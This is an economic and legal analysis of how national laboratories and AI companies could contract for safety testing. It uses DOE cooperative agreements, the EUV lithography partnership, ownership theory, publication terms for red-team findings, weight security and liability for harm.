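Public safety technology can remain unfinished for lack of money even when people want it. GAO reported in 2009 that Oak Ridge had developed a way to detect poisons in water supplies by monitoring their effect on algae. A company had licensed it and cities were interested, but nobody had paid for the prototype that the Environmental Protection Agency needed before it could certify the method. Officials at 14 of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories said that a lack of money for further development or testing was a significant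 obstacle.

### Delay, overhead and sudden endings

The most detailed evidence on how cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) worked comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *Improving the Effectiveness of Public-Private Research-and-Development Collaboration* (Ham and Mowery, 1998) examines five of the laboratory's agreements, each with a single company, and draws on interviews with staff on both sides in 1994 and 1995. The projects ranged from less than $1 million to more than $20 million.

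Negotiation and approval often took so long that they harmed the projects. Most laboratory teams couldn't start work before final approval, so scientists sometimes agreed on a plan with the company and then waited for months. By the time they could begin, the goals had often changed. In an AI project, the model might also have changed, so the partners would need to revise a red-team plan written for the earlier version.

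Laboratory researchers also often had to stop when the budget ran out, just after demonstrating a prototype. The company still had a lot of difficult technical work to do to turn the prototype into something it could manufacture. In several cases, laboratory staff kept helping informally without any budget. Red-teaming and retesting also come late in a project, and the partners shouldn't rely on unpaid help for them.

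Overhead was a particular problem for small projects because the laboratory's high charges and rigid internal budgets kept senior engineers from spending much time on them. A two-week test of a company's model could have the same difficulty. The company might choose the laboratory for its leading biologist and then get very little of that person's time. Some of the overhead presumably pays for the guards, safety staff and secure buildings that make the laboratory a good place for dangerous tests, so the partners can't simply negotiate it away.

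Ham and Mowery also concluded that CRADAs worked best when projects drew on a laboratory's historic mission. That supports using weapons laboratories to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon more than it supports using them to test an ordinary chatbot. But five cases at one laboratory can't show how common any of these problems were. The cases also date from the program's first years, and Mowery notes that the department later changed some policies in response to such problems.

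By 1994, standard procedures and contracts had cut the average time to process a CRADA from 32 weeks to 16. But 16 weeks is still about 40% of a nine-month Genesis Phase I project, so a team that discovers a dangerous ability halfway through has little time to negotiate a new CRADA to test it.

Laboratories later found faster ways to reach agreements. GAO reported that Brookhaven National Laboratory used contract terms that the department had approved in advance, and could sometimes complete an agreement in one day. Sandia and Los Alamos signed "umbrella" CRADAs with companies such as Goodyear and Chevron. These settled terms such as ownership and publication once, so the partners had to negotiate only the scope of each new job. AI developers could use an umbrella agreement to arrange access to laboratory experts before they know which faults a model will have.

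A company that hires the laboratory outright through a work-for-others agreement typically has to pay for 90 days of work in advance, so it pays the entire bill for a two-week test before the test starts. The department worried that taxpayers would otherwise have to cover the costs if a customer failed to pay. Small companies found it hard to raise the money, and the contractor that runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory sometimes used its own funds to help them.

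### What the laboratories had a reason to do

In *Reinventing public R&D*, Jaffe and Lerner (2001) examined how the laws of the 1980s affected 23 Department of Energy laboratories, using data from 1977 to 1997. At the start, the laboratories earned considerably fewer patents per research dollar than universities, but by the end they earned about as many. Later patents cited the laboratories' patents as often as before or slightly more, while citations to university patents fell. The laboratories therefore don't seem to have caught up by patenting weaker ideas.

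The increase in patents doesn't necessarily mean that the laboratories invented more. Livermore had worked with computer and laser companies since at least the 1960s but had made almost no effort to claim the resulting inventions. Some of the new patents may have covered the kind of work it was already doing. Either way, the laboratories sought more patents when Congress gave them a reason to. Red-teaming rarely produces anything to patent, so laboratories that want to do more of it will probably need a different reward.

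Money also influenced which projects the laboratories took on. In 1994 alone, Livermore received $55 million from the department for partnerships, and during this period it ran almost 200 joint projects, most of them small. Its officials came to feel that so many scattered projects distracted staff from the main programs. After Congress cut the money in 1995, Livermore dropped most of the projects that had little to do with its mission. A laboratory that tests AI models only because a temporary program pays for it could likewise stop testing when the funding ends.

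The Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory tied part of its contractor's pay to licensing income. Lockheed, which led the group that took over the laboratory's management in 1994, gave up several million dollars of its annual fee in return for 20% of the first $1 million in licensing payments, 30% of the second and 35% of anything beyond that. Researchers there founded ten companies based on the laboratory's technology in 1996, up from none in 1994. By the end of fiscal 1997, however, Lockheed had earned only about $130,000 from its share.

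In September 1998, the department decided to put the contract up for bids again instead of renewing it. It rated Lockheed's work on technology transfer highly, but was concerned about the company's worker safety record and its failure to carry out an environmental cleanup at the agreed price.

This looks like the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which a bonus for one task draws attention away from another. But the bonus may have had nothing to do with the safety problems. It was only $130,000, which is small for a company of Lockheed's size, and Jaffe and Lerner don't compare worker safety before and after the contract began. The case does show that the department was willing to reopen a contract partly because of safety, even when the contractor had done well at what the bonus rewarded. The remedy was slow, coming about four years after Lockheed took over.

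### Whether companies spent more of their own money

*The Influence of Federal Laboratory R&D on Industrial Research* (Adams, Chiang and Jensen, 2003) covers 220 industrial research laboratories belonging to 115 companies that made chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment and motor vehicles. Laboratories with a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) had more patents, spent more of their companies' money on research and devoted more resources to working with federal laboratories. The higher company spending is the opposite of what would be expected if free work by federal laboratories crowded out companies' own research. Without a CRADA, contact with federal laboratories went along with more federally funded research, but patenting stayed about the same.

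The proposed explanation is that a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) requires effort from both sides. A company has to put its own researchers on the project to understand and use what the laboratory discovers, so the public and private work complement each other.

The evidence for cause and effect is weaker than this explanation may suggest. The study asked research managers whether CRADAs were important to them. Mowery, who reviewed an earlier version, points out that it didn't count how many CRADAs a company had or what they cost. The study also included only publicly traded companies, which were fairly large. A company that was already expanding its research might both spend more and value CRADAs more, even if the agreements had no effect on its budget.

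At SEMATECH, by contrast, members probably cut their research somewhat, though that estimate is also uncertain. A plausible reason for the difference is that SEMATECH's members were rivals that could share tests each would otherwise have paid for separately. A weapons laboratory can offer equipment and expertise that a company doesn't have, so there is less private work to replace.

If Adams and colleagues are right that effort from both sides matters, a joint team of laboratory biologists and company engineers should raise the company's safety spending more than tests the laboratory runs alone. Nobody has tested this for AI safety, and a company could staff the team by moving engineers from its other safety work.

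### When companies paid for everything

In 1997, a group of chip makers led by Intel agreed to pay three national laboratories $250 million over three years to develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. It was the largest cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) in the Department of Energy's history, and its division of costs was unusual. Lithography prints circuit patterns on chips with light, and EUV's very short wavelength allows the finer patterns that today's most advanced AI chips need.

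The laboratories had begun this research with public money. When the department stopped funding its EUV program in the mid-1990s, Intel temporarily supported the researchers to keep them together, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). Intel, AMD and Motorola then formed a company, EUV LLC, which signed the agreement with Sandia, Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley. Other US companies could join for at least $5 million, according to *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (Semiconductor Digest, 1997).

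EUV LLC paid all of the laboratories' costs for the project. In return, it got the work of more than 100 researchers and the rights to the inventions they made under the agreement. The department kept the right to use the technology for defense without paying royalties. The companies planned to have exclusive access to the first commercial machines for two years.

Mowery thought this arrangement avoided several of the problems at Livermore. The companies controlled the research plan, so the laboratories had less reason to oversell their abilities when seeking matching funds from the department. The project was also large enough to interest senior researchers, and private money could allow a more gradual handover. The partners later extended the agreement to 2005 and authorized up to $65 million more, according to Sandia Lab News' *EUVL CRADA extended to 2005*.

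The same control would be a weakness in safety testing. EUV LLC and the laboratories both wanted the machine to work, but a laboratory that depends on a company's money has a reason not to search hard for faults that would delay the company's product. Full private funding can therefore make the test results less trustworthy.

### The price of national security conditions

The government contributed no cash to the EUV agreement, but it set conditions on who could benefit. None of the leading makers of lithography machines was American. Nikon and Canon of Japan had 79% of the world market for the main type of machine, and ASML of the Netherlands had 10%. EUV LLC wanted to bring in Nikon and ASML because it needed a manufacturer for the commercial version.

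In October 1997, four House Democrats objected that the Department of Energy's research agreement with Intel would give foreign companies "unprecedented access" to US defense laboratories. They sent the energy secretary 23 questions and accused the department of rushing to save laboratory jobs, according to AIP's *Congressional Challenge to DOE/Intel CRADA; DOE Hearing* (1997). Supporters replied that the companies paying for the research should be free to choose the best supplier.

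The agreement already had a "net U.S. benefit" clause that required participants to use the technology in support of American manufacturing. The energy secretary, Federico Peña, also said that any foreign company would have to manufacture in the United States for the first two years, according to Semiconductor Digest's *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question*. In practice, the government blocked licenses for Japanese suppliers. ASML joined in 1999 after promising to build a US factory, buy 55% of the parts for its EUV machines from US suppliers and share what it had learned in a European research program.

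These conditions may have left the companies with fewer suppliers to choose from. The former head of EUV LLC later wrote that the group had failed to recognize early on that the government would keep out Japanese suppliers, and that the exclusion had prevented strong competition. ASML is now the only company that makes EUV machines, which reportedly cost $350 million each in 2023. The exclusion probably isn't the only reason ASML has no competitors. Nikon spent years on a rival technology and stopped developing EUV machines in 2011 because the costs had risen so far.

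The government had this bargaining power because it controlled the laboratories. It could use the same power in a joint AI project, for example by giving a company access to scientific data and laboratory staff only if the company pays for an agreed set of safety tests. The conditions would have to be specific. EUV LLC signed an agreement with a "net U.S. benefit" clause and still expected to work with Nikon. An AI company could similarly agree to "adequate testing" without knowing what it would have to pay for.

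## Writing the ownership, licensing and publication terms

Intel and its partners paid the laboratories' full costs for EUV research and got the rights to the inventions in return. Companies that help pay for an AI model will want something similar. Ownership and license terms determine who earns money from a safer model, and so who is willing to pay to make it safer. Publication terms determine who finds out that a model is unsafe.

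### How the contracts fit together

A company that works with a national laboratory on a Genesis project has a funding agreement with the government and a Bridge Agreement with the laboratory. Unless the partners plan to publish everything, they also sign a data use agreement, which covers the ownership of models, data and tests.

The Bridge Agreement in the Department of Energy's mid-2026 templates involves no exchange of money, and its cover page just records an estimated value for each side's contribution. Each side's rights to its inventions come from its own contract with the department. The laboratory offers the company an option to negotiate an exclusive license to the laboratory's inventions for an agreed purpose.

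Some of the Bridge Agreement's routine terms affect safety work. The parties can't buy equipment jointly, so one of them has to buy and own any secure server the red team needs. Neither can bring in outsiders to do its share of the work without the other's written consent, so a company could block an evaluator the laboratory wants to hire. Either party can leave with 30 days' notice. Later changes need the department's approval, so the partners should settle the safety terms before they sign.

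The version for fully open projects doesn't allow the parties to exchange proprietary information, so a company can't use it to give the laboratory a secret model or a private set of tests. Fermilab's contract requires open terms for projects "including open research", a phrase that could also cover a project that publishes only some of its results. Partners in such a project should ask the department which version applies. The version with a data use agreement looks like a better fit, because it lets them release chosen items under an open-source license.

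### Who owns the model

The data use agreement covers "AI artifacts", which include datasets, code, models, prompts, outputs, documentation and tests. Background artifacts are those a party already owned before the project, and project artifacts are those the parties develop in it. Each party owns the project artifacts it develops alone, and the parties jointly own those they develop together.

Fine-tuned models have their own clause. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on data for a particular task, such as designing enzymes. The partners choose one of three options:

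- Under option A, the party that develops the fine-tuned weights owns them.
- Under option B, the parties own the weights jointly.
- Under option C, the laboratory owns the architecture and training code, and the company owns the task-specific weights. Each gives the other a free license, but only for government purposes and for work on the project.

The original model's license conditions still apply under both Option A and Option B. If the company owns the original model, a laboratory that owns the fine-tuned version may still need the company's permission to use that version after the project ends.

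### Who can deploy it, and when

The partners make a separate choice about who may deploy the model. If they choose the company, it gets a free, permanent license to deploy the project's models in the United States, whoever owns them. For two years after the project, the department and the laboratory may share unpublished project artifacts only within the government and with support contractors who agree to keep them secret. SEMATECH's members had a similar two-year advantage over other companies.

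If the partners choose the laboratory, the department and the laboratory get the deployment license. The company can still use the project's artifacts, but can distribute them only to its own support contractors. The template sets no end date for this restriction, so a company that hopes to sell the model later should negotiate one.

Either party can also mark project artifacts it produces as protected data, which keeps them from the public for five years. Under the department's standard notice, the five years start when the party first produces the data. If a three-year project finishes a model at the end of its first year, the protection lasts until the end of year six, but the laboratory's two-year restriction ends a year earlier. The deployment licenses take priority over the markings, so the laboratory could apparently distribute the model while it was still marked as protected. The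 partners should specify in writing which date applies.

### What economic theory predicts

A contract can't assign the rights to a particular safety improvement that nobody has thought of yet. It can only set a general rule for who will own future improvements. *The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) studies how that rule affects the chance of inventing anything.

*Organizational design of R&D activities* (Ambec and Poitevin, 1998) describes a model in which a research unit contributes effort and a customer contributes money. If the research unit owns the invention, it bargains with the customer over a license fee afterwards. Suppose the invention would be worth $10 million and an extra week of research raises the chance of success by one percentage point, adding $100,000 of expected value. A research unit that owns the invention and expects to get half its value gains $50,000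 from the extra week. If the customer owns the invention and owes no fee, the research unit gains nothing beyond its salary.

Ownership should go to the party whose extra contribution would make the most difference. In a joint AI project, that could be the company if its engineers will make most of the improvements, or the laboratory if its biologists will.

A small research firm may be unable to pay for ownership even when it would make the best use of it. Biotechnology offers some evidence. *The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998) found that research firms with more money kept more control over their joint projects. *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (Lerner and Tsai, 2000) examined 200 agreements that biotechnology firms signed between 1980 and 1995. Agreements that gave the larger partner most of the control when outside funding was scarce were significantly less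 successful than other alliances, and the parties were more likely to renegotiate them if funding improved.

*The Management of Innovation* (2017), a laboratory experiment with 576 participants that shares its title with Aghion and Tirole's paper, also found that ownership affected how much people invested. But when participants could communicate, customers refused less often to give up ownership to a research unit with no cash. These studies measured investment and commercial success, not safety, but they suggest that an AI startup with a good red team and little money could give up ownership too easily and then have less reason to look for improvements.

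Ownership can also help when the customer can't tell what the researchers are working on. Drug companies that fund biotechnology firms worry that the firms will spend the money on other projects. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2005) examines 584 agreements. When the parties couldn't name a specific product to develop, the agreement commonly let the drug company end it at any time and get broader rights to the research than if it had continued. In the paper's model, a payment due on termination discourages the drug company from ending a good project just to get those rights.

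A laboratory could use such a clause if it suspected that a company was charging product development to the red-teaming budget. Under the Genesis templates, its position is much weaker. The laboratory can leave with 30 days' notice, but it would lose access to the company's original model, because its license to the company's background artifacts covers only work under the agreement.

### When owners cut quality

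*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) addresses the related question of when a government should run a public service, such as a prison, itself and when it should hire a private company. The answer depends on the parts of quality that a contract can't specify.

In the model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. The manager can also put effort *i* into improving quality, which is worth *β(i)* after the cost of providing it. Each unit of effort costs one dollar. The best choices for society are where

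c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, so it ignores the damage to quality. To get paid for an improvement, however, it has to bargain with the government, and it expects to get half the gain. It therefore chooses

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

It cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. For example, suppose a company could spend $50,000 to reorganize its red team, which would save $100,000 but make the model worth $90,000 less to the public. The company would gain $50,000, but society as a whole would lose $40,000. The same company would turn down an improvement that cost $60,000 and was worth $100,000, because it would expect to be paid only $50,000.

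A public manager needs approval both to cut costs and to improve quality, so any damage to quality counts in the decision. But the manager gets at most half of the gain from either change, and less if the government could replace the manager and still use the idea. The manager therefore does too little of both. Public ownership is clearly better when cutting costs does almost as much damage as it saves, provided that either public employees are nearly as motivated to improve quality as private contractors or improvements don't matter much. National laboratories fit this model of public management only roughly, since contractors run most of them for the government.

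The model probably understates the problem for dangerous AI systems. Hart and colleagues assumed that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves, but skipping a $100,000 test could easily add more than $100,000 of expected harm. They also pointed out that competition gives suppliers the right incentives when customers can judge quality. Buyers of a biological design model can check its accuracy but have little reason to pay for protecting strangers.

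However, the model assumes that the parties can't share costs, whereas Genesis partners do. Dalen and Moen's *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs Are Contractible* adds cost-sharing contracts to the same framework. Under reimbursement, a company that pays 20% of the costs would save only $20,000 from a $100,000 cut, so it would have much less reason to make the cut than under a fixed payment, where it would keep the full amount.

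### A $1 million safety improvement

Suppose retraining a biological design model to refuse dangerous requests costs $1 million. The safer model brings in $1.2 million more from commercial customers and saves the laboratory $300,000, because its staff no longer have to review every request by hand. It also reduces expected harm to people outside the project by $2 million. The total benefit is $3.5 million, so somebody should pay for the retraining.

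The table shows each partner's gain before subtracting what it pays for the work. We assume that whoever owns the model collects the extra income, and we leave out the deployment license for now. Under option C, each partner needs the other's permission to sell the model, so they bargain and split the income equally.

| Ownership | Company gains | Laboratory gains | Who would pay $1 million alone |
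|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, company develops the weights | $1.2 million | $0.3 million | Company |
| Option A, laboratory develops the weights | $0 | $1.5 million | Laboratory |
| Option B, income split equally | $0.6 million | $0.9 million | Neither |
| Option C, income split equally | $0.6 million | $0.9 million | Neither |
| Open release | $0 | $0.3 million | Neither |

Under options B and C, the partners together gain $1.5 million, so both would be better off if the company paid $400,000 and the laboratory $600,000. But they have to agree on this split before the work starts. If the company pays for everything first and bargains afterwards, it gets $600,000 back and loses $400,000. The data use agreement has no rule for dividing income from a jointly owned model, so the partners should add one.

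Cost sharing can solve the same problem. If the company pays only 20% of the cost, or $200,000, it gains from the improvement under options B and C. It would still have no financial reason to pay that share if the laboratory owned the weights or the partners released the model openly.

The deployment license can change these results. If the company holds this license, it can sell access in the United States without paying the laboratory, even if the laboratory owns the weights. But this advantage may not last once the laboratory is free to distribute the model. If the $1.2 million comes in evenly over the four years after the project, the company will have earned only $600,000 by then, and new competitors could take much of the rest. The improvement may then be worth less than $1 million to the company, unless its rights to the original model keep competitors out.

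The example also depends on customers paying more for a safer model. If they didn't, the company would gain nothing from the improvement under any option. Changing the ownership terms can give a company a reason to pay for safety work that its customers value, but the government will probably have to pay for most of the work that only protects other people.

### Open release

Open release gives the benefits of a safer model to anyone who downloads it, including companies and universities that paid nothing. But outsiders may be able to remove the safeguards, so the reduction in expected harm could be less than $2 million.

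Releasing the model openly also removes the license income that could pay for safety work after the project. The illustrative $12 million project needed $600,000 for two years of security, monitoring and incident response. If a hosted service earned $3 million in those two years, a fifth of its income would cover that. An open model would cost less to look after, but it would still need the $100,000 budgeted for incident response, possibly with no income to pay for it. Partners can set that money aside before release, or find a company that earns money from hosting the model and will pay for repairs.

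The number of versions that need testing can also grow. ExecutiveGov reports that outside teams can help build specialized versions of Genesis-Science-1, the department's open-weight model, for uses such as laboratory assistants. A fix to the original won't automatically reach those versions, and each could have new faults.

Open release makes foreign testing easier. For two years after the funding agreement ends, a company needs the department's written approval to give foreign-controlled organizations access to unpublished project data. This includes letting an allied government's testing institute examine the weights in confidence. A free license to the general public is exempt, although export controls still apply.

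### Faults in the company's original model

Many joint projects will start from a model the company already owns. Suppose a red team finds ten serious faults in the fine-tuned version, each costing $50,000 to repair. Four come from the fine-tuning, and six were already in the original model. The project's budget clearly covers the first $200,000 of repairs. The other $300,000 would pay for changes to the original model, which is a background artifact, and the data use agreement doesn't assign that cost to anyone.

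The template leaves it unclear whether a background model becomes a project artifact if the parties improve it during the project. If it does, the laboratory could get rights to a new version of the company's main product. To avoid this risk, the company may prefer to repair the model outside the project at its own expense, or it could leave the model unrepaired.

A filter that blocks dangerous requests might cost the joint project less than repairing the original model, and it would clearly be a project artifact. But it wouldn't protect people who use the company's other products, which may have the same six faults. A repair would help those products too, so it is reasonable for the company to pay more than its usual 20% share.

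The partners can state that repairs to the original model remain the company's property, whoever pays for them. In return, the company can agree to investigate every serious fault the project finds and let the laboratory retest the repaired model. The laboratory also needs a license that covers retesting, because its current one is revocable and doesn't let it keep using background artifacts after the project, when someone may discover a new way to attack the model.

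### Who controls the tests and the results

Tests count as artifacts, so the party that writes a test suite owns it and can mark it as protected. The other party can use the suite during the project and for its own noncommercial research. A suite that the company wrote before the project is a background artifact, so the laboratory loses access to it when the project ends. If the model is still in use after that, the laboratory can't rerun those tests to see whether an update has made the model less safe.

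The data use agreement lets the parties publish benchmark results after both have reviewed them, but it sets no deadline for the review and doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. The Bridge Agreement gives each party 30 days to object in writing to a publication, and the publishing party only has to consider the objections. A company that wanted to hide a poor score could argue that the data use agreement gives it a veto, and a laboratory could dispute this.

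The department's payment schedule bars companies from keeping general test results confidential if they demonstrate breakthroughs or achievements. A test in which the model gave instructions for making a pathogen doesn't obviously fit that description. So the company might have to let the department publish the model's successes but could keep its failures confidential for five years. Every released model must come with a document describing its known risks, which would reveal some failures, but this rule doesn't cover models the partners never release.

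### Secrecy and publication

The strongest reason to keep safety findings secret is that some of them, such as prompts that extract instructions for a pathogen, would help attackers. Secrecy also keeps test questions useful, because a model can score well on published questions by having seen the answers in training. Companies may refuse to join a project, or to give the laboratory their best models, if they expect rivals to learn their trade secrets.

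Publication lets other developers look for the same fault in their own models and makes it harder for a company to exaggerate how safe its model is. Taxpayers have also paid for part of the work, which is another reason to publish it. The chance to publish could help attract good staff. Lerner and Malmendier describe research on drug companies that encouraged their scientists to do basic research as well as applied projects. Those companies were substantially more productive, apparently in part because top scientists wanted to work there. A laboratory that never lets its biologists publish their red-teaming work may have trouble keeping them.

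Much of this conflict disappears if the partners treat different kinds of findings differently. They can publish how they tested the model, how many attempts they made and how often it failed, while keeping the dangerous prompts and answers secret. The department requires a data management plan before it signs the funding agreement, and the plan has to identify which data it can release immediately. The partners can use it to list the safety results they will publish, then add terms such as these to the data use agreement:

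- Each party has 30 days to review safety results. It can object only to dangerous details, private information, export-controlled material or properly marked protected data. A low score is not a reason to object.
- The parties publish a summary of serious failures as well as achievements. If a failure could help attackers, they can wait until they have repaired it.
- Dangerous material carries its own label, separate from the one for protected data. The government gets unlimited rights to protected data it has received once the protection period ends, and a method for making a pathogen won't be any safer after five years.
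- The laboratory can keep using the tests and the company's original model for safety testing as long as anyone uses the project's model. It can't use them to develop a competing product.
- Whoever earns money from the model puts an agreed share of the income toward monitoring and repairs.

The safety-testing license may be the hardest to get, because a company may not want an outside laboratory to have its model for years. The company could keep the weights on its own computers and give the laboratory access for each round of tests. The laboratory could withhold a set of test questions from the company's engineers.

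## Assigning security costs and liability for harm

Whoever holds a model's weights has to guard them, and if someone steals or misuses the model, somebody has to pay for the harm. The Genesis sample agreements describe the security work in some detail but don't assign its cost. They require the company to cover many of the government's losses from lawsuits, but they don't require proof that the company could afford to do so.

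### Security duties in the sample agreements

The Department of Energy templates divide the security duties among the funding agreement, the Bridge Agreement and the data use agreement. No clause specifies who pays for any of them, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Duty | Who must act | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| Match security controls to the sensitivity of the data and models; limit and log access | Both partners | Each, for its own systems |
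| Use only approved cloud services | Both partners | Whoever uses the service |
| Report security incidents and coordinate repairs | Both partners | Open |
| Obey export controls | Each partner; the company must also report violations to the department | Each, for its own compliance |
| Work in the United States and keep out foreign organizations that lack approval | The company, which must also bind its subcontractors | The company |
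| Secure unpublished data if the company is failing | The company | The company, if it has any money left |

A short clause on cloud services can be expensive to comply with. Both partners must approve the service in advance, and its provider must be unable to keep their data or train on it. Where applicable, the service must also meet FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services, or an equivalent. A startup that uses an ordinary commercial account may have to move its whole project to another service.

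The department can add to this work after signing. If it finds a risk of foreign influence, it can demand tighter access rules or closer monitoring, and the company can't appeal. The company would probably have to pay for these measures itself unless its award reimburses costs. Even with reimbursement, it could charge only the project's share of the expense. If a new secure server holds four models and only one comes from the project, perhaps a quarter of the cost would qualify.

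The last duty in the table applies to a company in financial distress. If the department decides that the distress could put unpublished data in the hands of a country such as China or Russia, all rights to the data end immediately and the company must secure the data. A company that can't pay its engineers may be unable to do that. The partners could arrange in advance for the laboratory to take over storage, and reserve money for the move.

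### Why shared weights are poorly guarded

A thief needs only one copy of the weights. Suppose a laboratory, a cloud provider and a startup each hold one, and the yearly chance of theft is 1% at each of the first two and 5% at the startup. If these risks are independent, the chance that someone steals at least one copy in a year is 6.9%.

Halving the laboratory's risk lowers the total only to 6.4%, while halving the startup's lowers it to 4.4%. The laboratory's extra spending would achieve nothing against a thief who looks for the easiest target, because that thief would go to the startup anyway.

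The startup may still not pay for better security, because it bears only part of the loss. Suppose a theft would cost the startup $20 million, the laboratory $10 million and the public $30 million. Halving the startup's risk of theft prevents about $1.47 million of expected losses a year, of which the startup saves $490,000 and the laboratory $245,000. If the improvement costs $1 million a year, it is worth making, but the two partners together gain only $735,000. The government would have to contribute at least the remaining $265,000 a year on the public's behalf.

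Keeping a single copy of the model at the best-protected site avoids much of this problem, as long as the other partners can use it through a controlled connection. If each partner needs its own copy, the agreement can set a minimum security standard and reserve money to help the partner with the weakest security meet it. The startup's share of that reserve would have to be in its funding agreement with the department, not in the Bridge Agreement.

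### The two indemnities

A company in a Genesis project can give two indemnities, one in its funding agreement and one in the Bridge Agreement. They overlap, but the one in the funding agreement is much broader.

| | Funding agreement | Bridge Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | The government and its officers, agents and employees | The government and the contractor that runs the laboratory |
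| What it covers | Claims "of any character" resulting from the project | Injury and property damage from products, processes or services that the company or its licensees make, use or sell |
| Exceptions | Direct fault or negligence by the government's people; liability that allowable-cost rules may cover | Negligence, willful misconduct or omissions by the government or the contractor |

If a company sells a product based on the project's model and the product injures someone, both indemnities could apply. If patients sue because the project leaked their medical records, the funding agreement probably covers the claim, but the Bridge Agreement probably doesn't, because the leak caused no physical injury or property damage. The version of the Bridge Agreement for fully open projects has no indemnity, but a company that receives project money still gives the broader indemnity in the funding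 agreement.

The funding agreement's exception for government fault applies only "to the extent" that the fault caused the liability. If negligence by federal officials caused 40% of a $10 million liability, the company would cover the other $6 million.

Liability is less clear when a contractor-run laboratory is at fault. Suppose a contractor's engineer leaves the weights on an unprotected server. The Bridge Agreement excludes liability that results from the contractor's negligence, but the funding agreement excludes only the fault of government "officers, agents or employees". The partners could disagree about whether the engineer is an agent, and the company might then have to indemnify the government against a claim that the laboratory caused. One sentence in the funding agreement could prevent this by treating laboratory staff as government agents under the indemnity.

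The exception for allowable costs appears to mean that the company doesn't have to cover a liability it could charge to the award. The reimbursement template defines an allowable cost as one that is, among other things, reasonable and properly assigned to the project. The milestone template has the same exception but no definition, so it may have little effect there. Even under reimbursement, an award with $2 million left can't cover a $50 million claim in full.

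### "As is" terms and indirect losses

The partners also limit what they owe each other. Under the data use agreement, they provide the project's models "as is", and neither promises that the models are accurate or safe. The company does promise that, to the best of its knowledge, the models don't infringe anyone's intellectual property.

The Bridge Agreement also excludes consequential damages, which are indirect losses such as profits lost while a factory is closed. Suppose a laboratory uses a project model to control an experiment, and an error destroys a $300,000 instrument and delays other research at a cost of $1 million. The laboratory would probably have to bear the $1 million itself. It might recover the cost of the instrument, but without a warranty it would need another legal basis for the claim, such as carelessness by the company.

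Excluding consequential damages makes the security problem worse. If thieves take the weights from the laboratory, the company's lost sales are probably consequential damages, so the laboratory would owe nothing for them. The exclusion would protect the company in the same way if it lost something the laboratory values. The partners could make an exception, capped at perhaps $2 million, for losses caused by one of them ignoring the agreed security controls. That would give each a reason to protect the other without exposing either to an unlimited claim.

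These limits apply only between the parties that agreed to them. A third party who is harmed can still sue for any loss the law recognizes.

### When the company cannot pay

An indemnity is worth no more than the company can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 would lose the same amount whether an accident created $30,000 or $100,000 of liability. Such parties have too little reason to be careful, and they take part in risky activities too often.

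In the earlier safety-spending example, a model with no safety work had a 10% chance of causing $200 million of harm. Suppose the company is legally responsible for all the harm but has only $5 million. The first dollar it spends on safety reduces its own expected loss by only 50 cents, so it spends nothing.

If the company pays only 20 cents of each safety dollar, it adds safety spending until another dollar saves it only 20 cents. This happens when 0.5e^(−s) = 0.2, which puts safety spending at $0.92 million. The table shows how the result changes with the company's assets.

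| Company's assets | Safety spending if it pays the full cost | Safety spending if it pays 20% | Chance of accident if it pays 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0 | $0.92 million | 4% |
| $10 million | $0 | $1.61 million | 2% |
| $40 million | $1.39 million | $3.00 million | 0.5% |
| $200 million | $3.00 million | $4.61 million | 0.1% |

For the company with $5 million, the government pays about $0.73 million of the $0.92 million spent on safety, and expected harm falls from $20 million to $8 million. That is a good use of public money, but spending is still far below the best level of $3 million. To reach that level, the company should pay only 2.5% of safety costs, the same share it would bear of the harm. A company with $200 million would spend too much at a 20% share, but only if courts made it pay for all the harm.

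The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, the company owes nothing if it took the care the law requires. Shavell showed that the negligence rule gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, since enough care removes its liability completely. In the example, a company with about $74 million would do the full $3 million of safety work under a negligence rule, but only $2 million under strict liability. The company with $5 million would still do nothing, because it would rather risk losing everything than pay $3 million for certain.

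Limited assets can also affect which safety measures a company chooses. According to *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution*, a company that might be unable to pay for the harm it causes can prefer measures that make an accident less likely over those that make it less severe. For example, a company with $5 million would lose everything even if good incident response cut the harm from $200 million to $100 million. A small company's partners may therefore need to fund monitoring and incident response separately, even if the company is willing to pay for some testing.

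A cost share doesn't stop projects that shouldn't go ahead. Suppose a project would earn the company $1 million and benefit no one else. Even with the best level of safety spending, the safety work and the remaining expected harm would cost society $4 million. The company goes ahead because its own expected loss is only $0.5 million. A generous safety subsidy makes the project even more attractive to the company. The department has to reject such projects when it selects them.

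A large company can create the same problem by putting a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets. Partners should therefore check the finances of the company that signs the agreement, not those of its corporate group. The department can demand notice of a likely bankruptcy and then review the project, but by then there may be little money left to claim.

### Insurance, guarantees and public money

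None of the sample agreements requires liability insurance, and a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. In the example, a company that did $3 million of safety work could insure against the remaining risk for a fair premium of $1 million, but 97.5% of that premium would cover losses that the company could not have paid itself.

Shavell found that compulsory insurance works well if insurers can see how careful a company is and set its premium accordingly. The company then chooses the best level of safety spending, because each dollar of worthwhile safety work lowers its premium by more than a dollar. If insurers can't see how careful the company is, full insurance leaves it no financial reason to be careful. In the example, the fair premium would then rise to $20 million, four times what the company owns.

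An insurer can check who has access to a model's weights and whether the company keeps logs, but it is much harder to check how thoroughly a red team searched for dangerous abilities. Insurance is therefore better suited to security failures than to dangerous abilities that the red team missed, although insurers may have too little experience with either to set a fair price.

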